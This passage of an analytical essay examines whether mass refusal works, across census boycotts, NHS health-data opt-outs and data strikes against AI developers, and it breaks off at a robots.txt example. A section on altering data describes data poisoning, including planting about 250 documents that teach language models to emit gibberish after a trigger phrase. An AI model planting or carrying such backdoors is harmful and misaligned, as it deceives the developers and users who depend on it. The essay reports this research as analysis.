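Refusal may have worked much better in the Netherlands. Frohman writes that 30% of the Dutch population refused to return their forms in 1971 and that the next census, planned for 1981, was postponed indefinitely. However, his sources for this are two German press articles from early 1983, when the West German boycott was at its height.

The Dutch statistics office, CBS, gives a far lower figure. It received no survey data from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3% of the population. *Documentatierapport volkstelling 1971* (Schreven, 2004) describes census files with records for about 13.1 million people, which fits that percentage. A 30% refusal would have meant nearly four million missing people. Some accounts attribute the missing data to growing distrust of the government, but according to CBS, most of the 300,000 were not at home on census day and only a tiny number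 refused. CBS got the missing details from the municipalities, in what it called the administrative count.

The Dutch office has an obvious interest in a low refusal figure, but its 2.3% is much more reliable than the German newspapers' 30% because the office, unlike the newspapers, had to account for its missing records in a dataset that researchers still use. The 30% may be a garbled version of a result from pilot studies for the 1981 census, which indicated that 25% or more of people would not respond.

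The 1971 census drew protest, although few people refused to take part. One poster urged people to wear a star before the authorities forced them to, a reference to the Nazi persecution of Dutch Jews. On 12 February, about two weeks before the count, the economics minister, Roelof Nelissen, made two concessions. Officials would delete details about vulnerable groups after six months, and the state would not prosecute the children of Jews and resistance fighters for refusing to take part.

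The larger change came later, when the Netherlands gave up the traditional census. Vliegen explains in *From Census To Integrated Population Data Or Socio-Demographic Accounts* that the government postponed the 1981 census even though the law required it. The government then proposed to repeal that law and to combine register counts with sample surveys. Parliament withdrew the census law in 1991, and the country has not held a traditional census since 1971.

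The expected refusal mattered more here than the refusal that had already taken place. Municipal records could easily fill a 2.3% gap, but a gap of a quarter of the population would have been much harder to fill, especially for questions such as occupation, which the registers did not cover. The forecast probably strongly influenced the decision, though Frohman also points to the difficulty of agreeing on adequate privacy protection.

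West Germany received a similar warning from its trial census in Stuttgart, but the government went ahead. A recent court judgment had approved a full count, and the government was prepared to fine people on a large scale. It also saw the census as a test of its authority. In 1983 Zimmermann, the interior minister, had told the court that a state unable to count its citizens would have to abdicate politically.

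### Counting people without asking them

Germany eventually gave up the full count too. The government cancelled the 1991 census because of reunification, and in the mid-1990s officials tentatively decided to abandon the traditional method. In 2011 the statistical offices took population figures from the local registers, added records from the Federal Employment Agency, and identified households partly by shared addresses. They interviewed only a small share of the population in person.

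This outcome may be the easiest to credit to the boycotts, but the evidence that they caused it is weak. Frohman describes a methodological and political debate after 1987 but doesn't say what decided it. The Federal Statistical Office's 1992 review shows that shortly before the decision, officials wanted to send census takers door to door again, with more help from the registers. They also wanted to undo some of the new protections by requiring whoever opened the door to name everyone in the household, and by letting census takers ask the neighbours if nobody was ever at home.

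The review did connect registers with resistance. It stated that a census in large cities was no longer possible without extracts from the residents' register, partly because officials needed the names and addresses of people who were unwilling to answer. But they also needed these details for people who were merely out, and the register helped census takers find their way around confusing districts.

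The office wrote much more about cost. The federal government, the states and the municipalities had budgeted 715.7 million DM for the 1987 census, and the municipalities spent considerably more than their share of 340.7 million. The review attributed this to the extra data protection measures and the unexpectedly high number of forms returned by post, about a third nationally and half or more in large cities. Not everyone who posted a form did so out of distrust, since some census takers who had been made to do the job encouraged people to use the post to save themselves work.

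Cost therefore looks like a stronger motive than resistance for the move to registers, but the two are hard to separate because much of the extra cost came from safeguards that the lawsuits had won. The traditional census was an obvious candidate for replacement because it was expensive and unpopular, and parliament had to justify each one afresh. An alternative was already available. By 1988 the weekly *Die Zeit* was comparing the German census with Scandinavian-style register counts, though it preferred the German one.

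Many protesters of 1983 had feared a state that linked its files on every resident, and the court had ruled that linking registers would not be a milder alternative to the census. In 2011 statisticians linked the files anyway. A privacy group had complained to the court in 2010, but the court declined to take the case, and there was little public protest. One common explanation is that most people did not feel affected, because no census taker came to their door.

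Statisticians could draw on administrative records, but the 1983 judgment still barred them from passing identifiable answers back to the authorities for administrative use. Correcting the residents' register from the census, which had caused so much alarm in 1983, remained unlawful.

But the protesters' main tactic no longer worked. In 1987 a household could delay the count by not returning its form, and the state turned to the register only after fines had failed. In 2011 the state started with the register. Someone who wanted to stay out of that census would have had to avoid registering an address or taking an ordinary job, which is much more to ask of people than leaving a form empty.

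## Have mass opt-outs from health records stopped their use?

English health records are the closest later parallel to the West German census, because a public body again wanted data on everyone. The National Health Service (NHS), the state-funded health system, registers nearly the whole population with general practitioners (GPs), the family doctors who keep each patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Since 2013, health officials and researchers have tried three times to use those records nationally for purposes other than treating the patient, and each attempt was halted.

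English patients' records already exist, so patients can't refuse by leaving a form blank, the way census boycotters could. They have to find the right opt-out procedure, but nobody fines them for using it. Doctors also have a say, because each GP practice is the legal controller of its patients' records and decides who else may have them, as Ali explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026).

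### How a patient refuses

England has two opt-outs. A type 1 opt-out, recorded by the GP practice, stops information leaving the practice for anything except the patient's own care, according to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*. The national data opt-out, which replaced an older "type 2" version in May 2018, is recorded centrally. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* explains that the choice stays attached to the patient's NHS number, even after death, unless the patient changes it. Where the policy applies, organisations must check for national opt-outs before releasing confidential patient information for research or planning, and remove the whole record of anyone who has opted out.

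Neither opt-out affects treatment. The national one has exceptions, including one for the pandemic, and it protects only "confidential patient information". Its reach therefore depends largely on whether officials still treat a record as confidential after removing the name, and patients cannot easily tell which projects it covers. Before the national opt-out existed, the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), accepted the method NHS Digital used to anonymise hospital records. Campaigners complained that this let the agency ignore patients' objections, as HSJ reported in *NHS Digital is compliant with anonymisation code of practice, ICO says*. Yet Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024) write in *NHS national data opt-outs* that the national opt-out does apply to many de-identified research datasets.

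### Two plans for a national database

The first attempt, care.data, was an NHS England plan to combine GP and hospital records in one national database. NHS England paused it in February 2014 after doctors' organisations and campaigners complained that patients had heard too little about it. The government closed it in July 2016.

Patients began opting out in large numbers in 2014, but officials published no statistics until 2016, according to *Opt out rates over time* (2026), a paper by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential. Those statistics showed about 1.46 million type 1 opt-outs and 1.23 million type 2 opt-outs, mostly from the same people. The public therefore could not have known how many people had opted out when care.data was paused. Officials may have had a rough idea, but losing 2 or 3% of records would not have made the database useless. Tazare and colleagues attribute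 care.data's failure to a lack of public trust, which fits the record better than a shortage of data. The lasting gain was the national opt-out, a concession that followed the programme's collapse.

The government tried again on 12 May 2021 with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a planned central database of coded GP records in which a pseudonym would replace each patient's identity. Patients had until 23 June to object, and campaigners urged them to do so. Between the end of May and the end of June, 1,339,862 people registered a national opt-out, and the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%.

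Ministers postponed the collection twice. On 8 June they moved the start from July to September, probably before most of that month's opt-outs had arrived. On 19 July a health minister, Jo Churchill, wrote to GPs that collection would begin only when several conditions were met, including clearing the backlog of opt-outs and being able to delete the data of people who objected later. The letter is the best evidence from any of the three episodes that patients' refusals affected a decision, because the opt-outs had created work that officials had to finish first. They had also shown how badly the launch had gone. Doctors' bodies had asked for a delay too, so the opt-outs weren't the only pressure on ministers.

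Parliament probably had less influence on the postponement. The Health and Social Care Committee's *General practice data for planning and research* (2021) records a hearing on 20 July, the day after the letter, so the questioning there did not bring about the postponement. Ministers may still have wanted to settle the matter before they faced the committee.

Many of the people who opted out had used the less effective form. According to medConfidential, NHS England had directed people to the national opt-out, while the type 1 opt-out kept records inside the GP practice. Type 1 opt-outs grew by only about a quarter. If the collection had gone ahead, the GP records of most people who had newly opted out would still have entered the central database, whatever officials later removed before sharing the data.

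### Did people come back?

The collection never started, so patients who had objected only to that plan could have withdrawn their opt-outs. The published totals suggest that few did. The figures before 2018 count type 2 opt-outs, and the December 2017 figure comes from *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data*, a study of how refusal varied across the country.

| Date | National opt-outs | Share of patients | Source |
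| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 1,228,832 | 2.2% | medConfidential |
| December 2017 | 1,403,335 | 2.39% | *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* |
| End of May 2021 | 1,683,420 | 2.77% | Tazare and colleagues |
| End of June 2021 | 3,023,282 | 4.97% | Tazare and colleagues |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104 | 5.40% | NHS England |

The share of patients opting out had already reached 5.39% by November 2021 and hardly changed over the next three years. These are net totals, so some people may have opted back in while others opted out. By contrast, fines wore down the 1987 census boycott within months. Staying out of NHS research costs nothing and requires no further action.

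In 2018 the government wrote to people with a type 2 opt-out to tell them about the new system. The letter encouraged them to opt back in, according to medConfidential, but the total number of opt-outs rose in the following months.

### The model trained on 57 million people

NHS England still had GP records after the 2021 plan failed. It had begun collecting them in 2020 for work on Covid-19, and it kept doing so. The dataset contained the coded GP history of every patient in England without a type 1 opt-out. NHS England collected it on the understanding that officials and researchers would use it only for the pandemic.

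Researchers at University College London and King's College London used it, with other health data, to train an AI model called Foresight. The model works like the ones behind chatbots, but predicts the next event in a patient's medical history instead of the next word. The UCLH Biomedical Research Centre announced in *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that the model was learning from the data of 57 million people, "from which personal information has been stripped away".

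As in the 1983 census, removing names gives little protection. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the ICO, gives the example of a woman who has had three children. Her children's birth dates stay in her record, and the combination is almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who knows those dates could find the rest of her medical history.

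The national opt-out did not keep people's records out of Foresight. According to the complaint, NHS England relied on the emergency exception and did not apply the opt-out to the pandemic data, though the GP dataset did exclude patients with a type 1 opt-out. medConfidential counted 3.46 million national opt-outs and 2 million type 1 opt-outs in March 2025. On those numbers, at least 1.4 million people had told the NHS not to use their records for research but had no type 1 opt-out to keep their GP histories out of the training data.

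Doctors got the project paused. On 29 May 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners emailed NHS England, asking it to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, according to *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a set of slides by one of the model's researchers. The committee said that GPs had not known their Covid data was training an AI model. Within a week, NHS England had agreed to pause while its data protection officer investigated, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns*.

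The doctors could not withhold the data from Foresight because they had already supplied it years earlier for a stated purpose. In RCGP (2025), the college's chair objected "as data controllers" that its use might have gone beyond that purpose. NHS England also depends on GPs for future data, which must have made the email harder to ignore than a patient's letter. NHS England may already have been moving towards what the doctors wanted, as its independent advisory group had discussed the project on 15 May and called it "novel".

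The pause also revealed that the project had been approved by Health Data Research UK, a charity that had been deciding internally which projects could use the pandemic data. NHS England ended that arrangement in June 2025 and sent the charity's pending projects to the advisory group, which declined to support most of them. The group's published minutes record this, so it comes closer to a verified change than anything else in the three episodes.

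NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says that the project is "currently paused", and medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the researchers have not submitted it for approval since. No binding rule followed. According to the campaigners, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and that NHS England, not the charity, was responsible for the data. The ICO's reasoning is hard to check because the investigation report does not appear to be public. The ICO also withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England when someone asked for it, as its log entry *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows.

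The halt also came after the model had been trained. According to the researchers' August 2026 preprint, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length, they had trained several versions, including one on the full dataset, and tested the model's predictions of Covid outcomes before they lost access. They had not taken any results out of NHS England's secure computing environment, and the halt prevented further use of the model.

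### Do opt-outs spoil the research?

Many medical researchers object that opt-outs damage studies that would help everyone. The damage could take two forms, and the simpler is that studies get smaller. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults looking for a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. With complete data, the study has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. The loss is small at today's opt-out rates, though it matters more for rare diseases and small groups.

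Bias is the more serious worry because a larger study does not remove it. Suppose that anxiety and a rare cancer are unrelated, and that 5% of people with neither condition opt out, along with 10% of those with one and 20% of those with both. If a tenth of the population has anxiety and a hundredth has the cancer, the overall opt-out rate is about 5.6%, close to the actual rate. But the remaining data includes too few people with both conditions, so the odds of cancer look about 6% lower among anxious patients, which a researcher could mistake for a real effect.

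Patients who opted out differed from other patients. By the end of June 2021, 5.53% of women and 4.41% of men had opted out. The rate was 6.37% among people in their thirties and 1.38% among children under ten. It ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham, with no clear link to deprivation. An earlier analysis found higher rates among Black patients than among White or Asian patients.

Some of the variation in opt-out rates may come from doctors. *National data opt out programme*, a study of maternity statistics, notes that some practices had opt-outs for every patient in 2018, which raises doubts about whether the patients had chosen this themselves. medConfidential says fewer than ten practices account for a tenth of all type 1 opt-outs, and suspects that some of them may have treated an unanswered question as a refusal.

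Surveys are a poor guide to who has opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* found that people who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data protections (64% against 52%). But around 20% of people in various polls say they have opted out, about four times the real share, so most of the people who said so probably had not.

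medConfidential argues that the harm is always hypothetical. It says that England's cancer registry predicted disaster from opt-outs and that none came. This is fair as a reply to the more alarming claims, but the lack of proven harm is weak evidence, because measuring the bias would take the very records that are missing. Tazare and colleagues accept that they cannot quantify the effect either. On the evidence so far, opt-outs at around 5% make some studies less reliable without making national health data useless. That also means refusal on this scale puts little pressure on the NHS through scarcity.

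### What patients are refusing in 2026

In February 2026 the government gave the pandemic GP data a second purpose, allowing health studies to use it for participants who have given explicit consent. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* lists three applicants, including UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. Type 1 opt-outs still apply, according to medConfidential's *The Biobank Direction* (2025). This opt-in system for research is much narrower than the 2021 plan, though doctors' representatives doubted that the consent rule would work in practice.

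The current protest is about the Federated Data Platform, software that the American company Palantir supplies to connect NHS data. James Frith, the minister for health innovation, told MPs in August that opt-outs had risen by about 60,000 in four months and that he was worried about mistrust of Palantir (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). Those 60,000 people are about 0.1% of the population. According to the article, the 2021 plan pushed the opt-out rate from below 1% to above 5%, but the published counts put the starting point at 2.77%.

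Their opt-outs don't keep their data off the platform. In April another health minister confirmed in a written answer to Parliament that the national opt-out does not currently apply to it (Ahmed, 2026, *NHS*). He attributed this to the kind of products on the platform, not to any special legal order. Palantir's critics are using the opt-out as a petition, which has worked to the extent that a minister wrote to Parliament about it.

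Some campaigners have turned to GPs, who can withhold more data than individual patients can. In August 2026 the patient group Just Treatment described its efforts to get GPs to keep data off Palantir's platform (*NHS patients urge GPs to prevent sharing of data with Palantir's platform*, 2026). This approach depends on GPs keeping control of the records, and Ali describes a proposal to shift that control from clinicians to politicians. If it becomes law, doctors could still complain about a future project like Foresight, but not as the records' legal controllers.

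## Can withholding data make an AI model worse?

When about 5% of English patients opted out of research, studies lost a little precision but the national data remained useful. People who withhold text or images from an AI developer also struggle to have much effect, and the pool of data is much larger. Experiments since 2019 suggest that a data strike usually makes a model only slightly worse. It can do more damage on a subject where a few people or organisations hold most of the data.

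### Three kinds of leverage

Vincent and colleagues use "data leverage" for the power that people have over technology companies because the companies' products depend on their data. Besides data strikes, their 2021 framework covers two other tactics. In data poisoning, people supply false or altered data so that a system learns the wrong things. Some Uber and Lyft drivers have given false information about their availability, for example, and some internet users run software that clicks on every advertisement, which makes the record of their clicks useless. In conscious data contribution, people give their data to a competitor of the company they want to influence. Vincent and Hecht (2021) proposed this tactic in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*

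| Tactic | What a small group can do | Main obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data strike | Very little against a company with plenty of data | Strikers often get a worse service themselves |
| Data poisoning | A lot, if nobody detects it | The company looks for false data, and supplying it may be illegal |
| Conscious data contribution | A lot for a small competitor | The competitor may lack the money or customers to challenge the company |

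The tactics can overlap. If a company detects poisoned data and deletes it, the poisoning has the same effect as a data strike. A user who moves to a rival service and deletes the old account withholds data from one company and supplies it to another.

Losing a small group's data barely affects a large company, but the same data can help a new competitor a great deal. Vincent and colleagues cite an estimate that a competitor given data by about 20% of a system's users could reach around 80% of its best possible performance. Giving data to a competitor is less promising against the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the competitor still needs enormous computing power. The 2021 framework makes this point about GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Anyone may train a model on Wikipedia, but volunteers who improve it mostly help the firms that can afford the computing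 power.

### The simulated strikes of 2019

Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, simulated strikes against recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products to each user. They used two sets of ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation service. One has one million ratings by 6,040 people, and the other has 20 million by about 138,000.

For each strike, they picked users at random, from 0.01% to 99% of the total, and deleted their ratings. They trained the recommender on the rest and checked how well it ranked the films people had liked. Because the result depends on which users strike, they repeated each size of strike 250 times with the smaller collection and 40 times with the larger. Strikers kept using the service as guests, and because the recommender had no data on their tastes, it ranked films for them by average rating.

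With all the data in the smaller collection, the recommender picked out 77.4% of the films that people had liked. A strike by 30% of users cut this to 76.7%. Ranking films by average rating alone would have picked out about 76.0%, so the strike wiped out half of what personal recommendations had added. The researchers argued that this narrow margin is worth $1 billion in revenue to Netflix.

The same percentage of strikers did less damage when there was more data.

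| Strike by 30% of users | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of strikers | About 1,800 | About 41,400 |
| Benefit of personal recommendations lost, all users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Benefit lost by users who did not strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger collection, the remaining users had much the same tastes as the strikers, so the recommender could still learn those tastes from them. Strikers would have had to make up 77% of users to worsen everyone else's recommendations as much as 30% did in the smaller collection. Most of the 37% loss came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse.

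That makes strikes against language models less promising, because these models can serve people without having their data. A chatbot works as well for a novelist who keeps her books out of its training set as for anyone else. Of the harms in the simulations, only the harm to other users applies to language models, and it almost disappeared in the larger collection.

Groups with unusual tastes had more effect. In further simulations, half the members of a particular group went on strike. When the group was under-18s, recommendations for the other under-18s got worse by 0.27%, nine times the loss for everyone else. The ratio was seven to one for horror fans and only 1.1 to one for men, who made up most of the users. This is probably because other people's ratings cannot stand in for rare tastes, though a few extreme groups account for much of the statistical link between unusual tastes and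 a strike's effect. One drawback of these strikes is that a strike by women would mainly make the service worse for other women.

Leaving the service did far more damage than withholding data. When 30% of users left, the share of liked films that the recommender picked out fell from 77.4% to 53.9%, mainly because those users no longer received recommendations. When users leave, a company also loses their business as well as their data.

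The simulations left out customers who might quit because the recommendations had got worse, so the researchers treated their results as a lower bound. But 30% is hard to reach. For Netflix it would have meant about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

### Why the first losses hardly matter

The simulations fit a pattern that researchers have found in many kinds of machine learning, in which each extra batch of data improves a system less than the one before. A developer with a great deal of data can therefore lose some of it with little effect on the system's performance.

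Suppose that a model's error falls as N to the power −0.1, where N is the amount of data. If people withhold 10% of the data, the error rises by about 1.1%, because 0.9 to the power −0.1 is about 1.011.

| Share of data lost | Error compared with before | Rise in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.011 times | About 1% |
| 50% | 1.072 times | About 7% |
| 90% | 1.259 times | About 26% |

If a model's error is proportional to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.1, strikers would have to remove about 61% of the data to raise the error by 10%. That exponent is only illustrative, because the real value varies with the task and the type of model. With an exponent of −0.3, losing half the data would raise the error by about 23%.

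The same arithmetic applies to a single subject, where a small group can remove a large share of the text. Suppose 200 engineers on a web forum have written, in equal amounts, nearly all the available text about repairing a certain ship's engine. If 180 of them delete their posts, the model's error on questions about that engine rises by about 26%. Deletions by 180 people chosen at random from the whole web have no measurable effect.

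The engineers' real effect would probably be smaller, because other websites may have copied their posts and a model also learns about engines in general from other text. They would also have little bargaining power if few of the developer's customers asked about that engine. Rare data gives people bargaining power when somebody is willing to pay for what it makes possible, so a medical publisher is in a better position than a forum of hobbyists.

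### Language models trained without the refused data

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on language models in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* They took a large collection of educational web pages and removed every page whose website was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, even if the site had allowed crawlers when the page was copied. This cut the text by 8%. They trained one model on the full collection and another on the filtered one. Both were small, with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

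The model trained without the refused pages averaged 42.8% across ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%. The first model was ahead only because of one test, which involved working out what a pronoun refers to. On the other nine, it was about 0.3 points behind on average. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so other pages replaced the refused ones. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a developer loses some variety but still has as much text as it can use. This is probably realistic for the web today, but it would not be if most sites refused.

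To simulate a refusal by every news publisher, the researchers then removed the sites of 1,158 publishers from the filtered collection. This cut the text by about another 4%, and the average score was 42.6%. Scores on tests of political claims and of facts that change over time did not drop either, although news articles should have helped most with those subjects.

Blocking a site does not remove copies of its articles from other sites. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long identical passage with an article from *The New York Times*. After the researchers removed the sites that blocked crawlers, the figure was 0.267%, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of these passages came from republished articles.

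The refusals had some effect. The model trained without the refused pages did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on statements altered to mislead AI models. It also reproduced slightly less of the *Times* articles word for word, and scored 27.5% instead of 28.9% on factual questions about them. A publisher that mainly wants to stop a model from reproducing its articles might count this as a modest success.

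To look for gaps in particular subjects, Fan and colleagues started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of filtered text. They then trained it on another 100 billion tokens, using either filtered text alone or filtered text plus refused pages on one subject.

| Subject of the refused pages | Test | Without them | With them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News | Questions about Reuters articles | 65.1% | 64.6% |
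| News | Facts that change over time | 52.8% | 54.1% |
| Medicine | Questions from biomedical research | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Medicine | Claims about health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% |
| Mathematics and science | School and introductory college science | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Medicine was the only subject in which scores improved on both tests. The 1.3-point gain on changing facts looks similar, but much of it may be noise, because adding mathematics and science pages lowered the same score by 0.9 points. The largest medical gain amounts to about 4% fewer errors.

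The medical gap did not show up clearly in a model trained on only 100 billion tokens in total. It may therefore grow with training, as a model learns the basics and starts to benefit from specialist pages. That would matter for commercial models, which are trained on far more text, but Fan and colleagues lacked the computing power to test this.

#### Using only text with permission

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger refusal in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected only text that is out of copyright or under an open licence, which lets anyone reuse it for any purpose. In effect, this is an opt-in system that treats silence as refusal. The eight-terabyte collection includes research papers, computer code, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia.

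Two models with seven billion parameters each, one trained on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion, performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2, earlier Meta models with the same number of parameters and similar amounts of training. The one-trillion-token model outperformed the most comparable models on more than half the tests and was especially good at writing code and answering academic questions. It did worse on everyday common sense, such as predicting how an ordinary scene continues or choosing a practical way to do a household task.

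Kandpal and colleagues point out that their collection has few personal blogs, tutorials, or pages about hobbies and sports, which matter a lot for one of the tests on which models trained on it did badly. This qualifies the lesson about rare data. Specialist writing is plentiful under open licences because many research funders require them, while everyday writing is common on the web but seldom openly licensed. Under an opt-in rule, everyday writing might therefore be harder to replace than specialist writing.

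The supply of openly licensed text is also limited. After filtering, the collection held about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens, and the researchers reached a trillion by repeating many sources six times. For the two-trillion model they repeated some sources up to 16 times, which they expected to bring diminishing returns. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens, more than 20 times the size of the filtered collection. Qwen3, a Chinese model similar in size to the researchers' models but trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both of them on most tests. The experiment shows that open text is enough to train a decent small model, but it is much weaker evidence about the largest ones.

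#### The Swiss model

A group of Swiss universities and a national computing centre came closer to commercial scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two models, with 70 billion and eight billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied the crawler rules that the largest websites had in January 2025 to pages copied as far back as 2013, which removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

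| Model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 67.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 67.3% | 66.7% |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 65.8% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.4% | 53.2% |

The large Apertus model was as good with language as Meta's but scored almost eight points lower on facts. The evidence that leaving out the refused pages caused this gap is weak. The small Apertus model's training data went through the same filter, yet the model scored higher on facts than its Meta counterpart. The two families also differ in many other ways. About 40% of the Apertus text was in languages other than English, and its developers also removed the most toxic documents and used a training method that discourages word-for-word recall.

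A large model can store more obscure facts than a small one, so it might lose more when pages are missing from its training data. To find out, someone would have to train two large models that differ only in whether their training data includes the refused pages, as Fan and colleagues did with small models. That would be expensive, and the companies that could most easily afford it have little reason to publish the result.

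### Altering data instead of withholding it

A group can influence a model with far fewer members by altering its data than by withholding it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Members agree on a signal, an unusual feature that they add to their data, and always pair it with the answer they want the model to learn. Freelancers might put the same rare character in their CVs and list the same skill, so that a program that sorts CVs learns to associate the character with the skill.

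Hardt and colleagues proved a lower limit on how often this works:

S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

- **S** is the group's success: the chance that the model gives the group's answer when it meets the signal.
- **α** (alpha) is the group's share of the training data.
- **ξ** (xi) is the rarity of the signal, measured as the share of other people's data that already carries it. A smaller ξ means a rarer signal.
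- **Δ** (delta) measures how strongly that other data points to a different answer. It is 0 if the group's answer is already the most common one, and 1 if all the examples agree on something else.

The formula assumes the model learns the patterns in its data as well as possible. When a model falls short of this, the researchers subtract a further amount.

In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a group that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time if its signal appears by chance in 0.01% of other people's data. If the group also supplies only 0.01%, the guaranteed success rate is close to zero. A group can therefore lower its critical mass by choosing a rarer signal. A tiny group can succeed because it only has to outnumber the people who use its signal by accident, while strikers have to remove a large share of all the data.

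Hardt and colleagues tried this on tens of thousands of CVs from a platform for freelance work. Over more than 2,000 training runs, the results closely followed the theory. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested a strategy in which fans add one artist's song to their playlists at carefully chosen places. With less than 0.01% of the training data, the fans could get the song recommended up to dozens of times as often as similar songs. However, in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action*, Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues (2024) found that success depends heavily on the training method, which the developer chooses.

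Security researchers found a similar effect in language models when they planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). About 250 documents were enough for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

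The effects in such results are narrow, so they don't show that altering data is much more powerful than a strike. The gibberish appeared only after the chosen phrase, and the model otherwise worked normally. A group could promote a song or cause a nuisance this way without making the model noticeably worse for most people.

Altered data is also hard to bargain with. Vincent and colleagues imagine a group that poisons its data and offers the "antidote" in return for a concession. But to make the threat believable, the group may have to show the company what it has done. The company can then find and delete the poisoned data, which has the same effect as a data strike too small to matter. Poisoning also involves deception, can harm other users, and may fall under laws against computer fraud.

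Tools that protect images have a related problem. They make small changes that people hardly notice but that cause AI models to misread a face or an artist's style. Smart warned in 2021 that such tools against facial recognition typically came without strong guarantees. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) later tested tools for artists in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, and found that simple, widely available techniques could get around all the tools they tested. Artists also cannot change copies of an image that others have already downloaded, so developers can wait for a better way to undo the protection. The tools may still make copying harder for someone in a hurry.

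### What developers can use instead

Even if everyone joined a data strike, developers would keep the data they already have. Suppose a developer has collected the same amount of text every year for 13 years, and tomorrow the whole web refuses further collection. A year later, the developer would have thirteen fourteenths of the text it would otherwise have had. On the illustrative curve, its error would be only about 0.7% higher. This average understates the loss on that year's events, because the developer would have no text about them.

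Deleting the older data does little if the company keeps models already trained on it, a practice Vincent and colleagues call "data laundering". A deletion strike therefore also needs a law or regulator with power over those models.

Developers also discard most of the data they collect. For the later stages of training, Hernández-Cano and colleagues used an automatic filter to keep only the best 10% of their web text in 20 major languages. They would probably have discarded a randomly chosen page even if its owner had not refused. Refusals by well-edited reference sites and specialist publishers should harm a model more than refusals by the same number of ordinary sites, though the news experiment shows that even good sources can be replaceable.

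Where a source does matter, a developer can pay for it. A publisher that blocks crawlers can profit from its refusal by selling a licence, but a user who deletes a few posts in protest achieves very little if the platform licenses everyone else's. The price of a licence suggests how hard the material is to replace, although the developer may be paying as much to avoid lawsuits as to get better data.

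Synthetic data is a less certain replacement. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (Mitra, Cramer and Gurevich, 2024) describes the worry that models will deteriorate if they train on web pages that earlier models wrote, which researchers call "model collapse". This worry is mainly about AI text that gets into a training set unnoticed. A developer that makes synthetic data on purpose, as OpenAI does, can check it and throw out the bad parts, so people who withhold their writing cannot count on model collapse to make it increasingly valuable.

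In some fields, models can also improve without much new human writing. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can train a model on problems by rewarding correct answers. This works less well for medical advice or local news, where someone has to find out what is true before a computer can check an answer.

Withheld data is hardest to replace when the buyer wants something specific. A studio that wants to copy a famous actor's voice cannot use another actor's recordings instead. A hospital's patient records have no equivalent on the open web. A model that finished training in May cannot have learned about a June court ruling, though a chatbot may be able to look it up.

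## Do crawler blocks keep work out of training sets?

A publisher whose articles are hard to replace has bargaining power only if it can keep AI developers from copying them. Most publishers who try do so by blocking crawlers, which stops several large companies from fetching their pages. But each block covers only one website, from the day its owner sets it up, while a training set may include pages copied from many websites over more than ten years.

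### How a website refuses a crawler

The usual tool, robots.txt, dates from 1994. The owner saves a short text file at a fixed address on the site, and a crawler that follows the convention reads it before fetching anything else. Calvano (2025) gives an example in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that refuses GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI:

```
User-Agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

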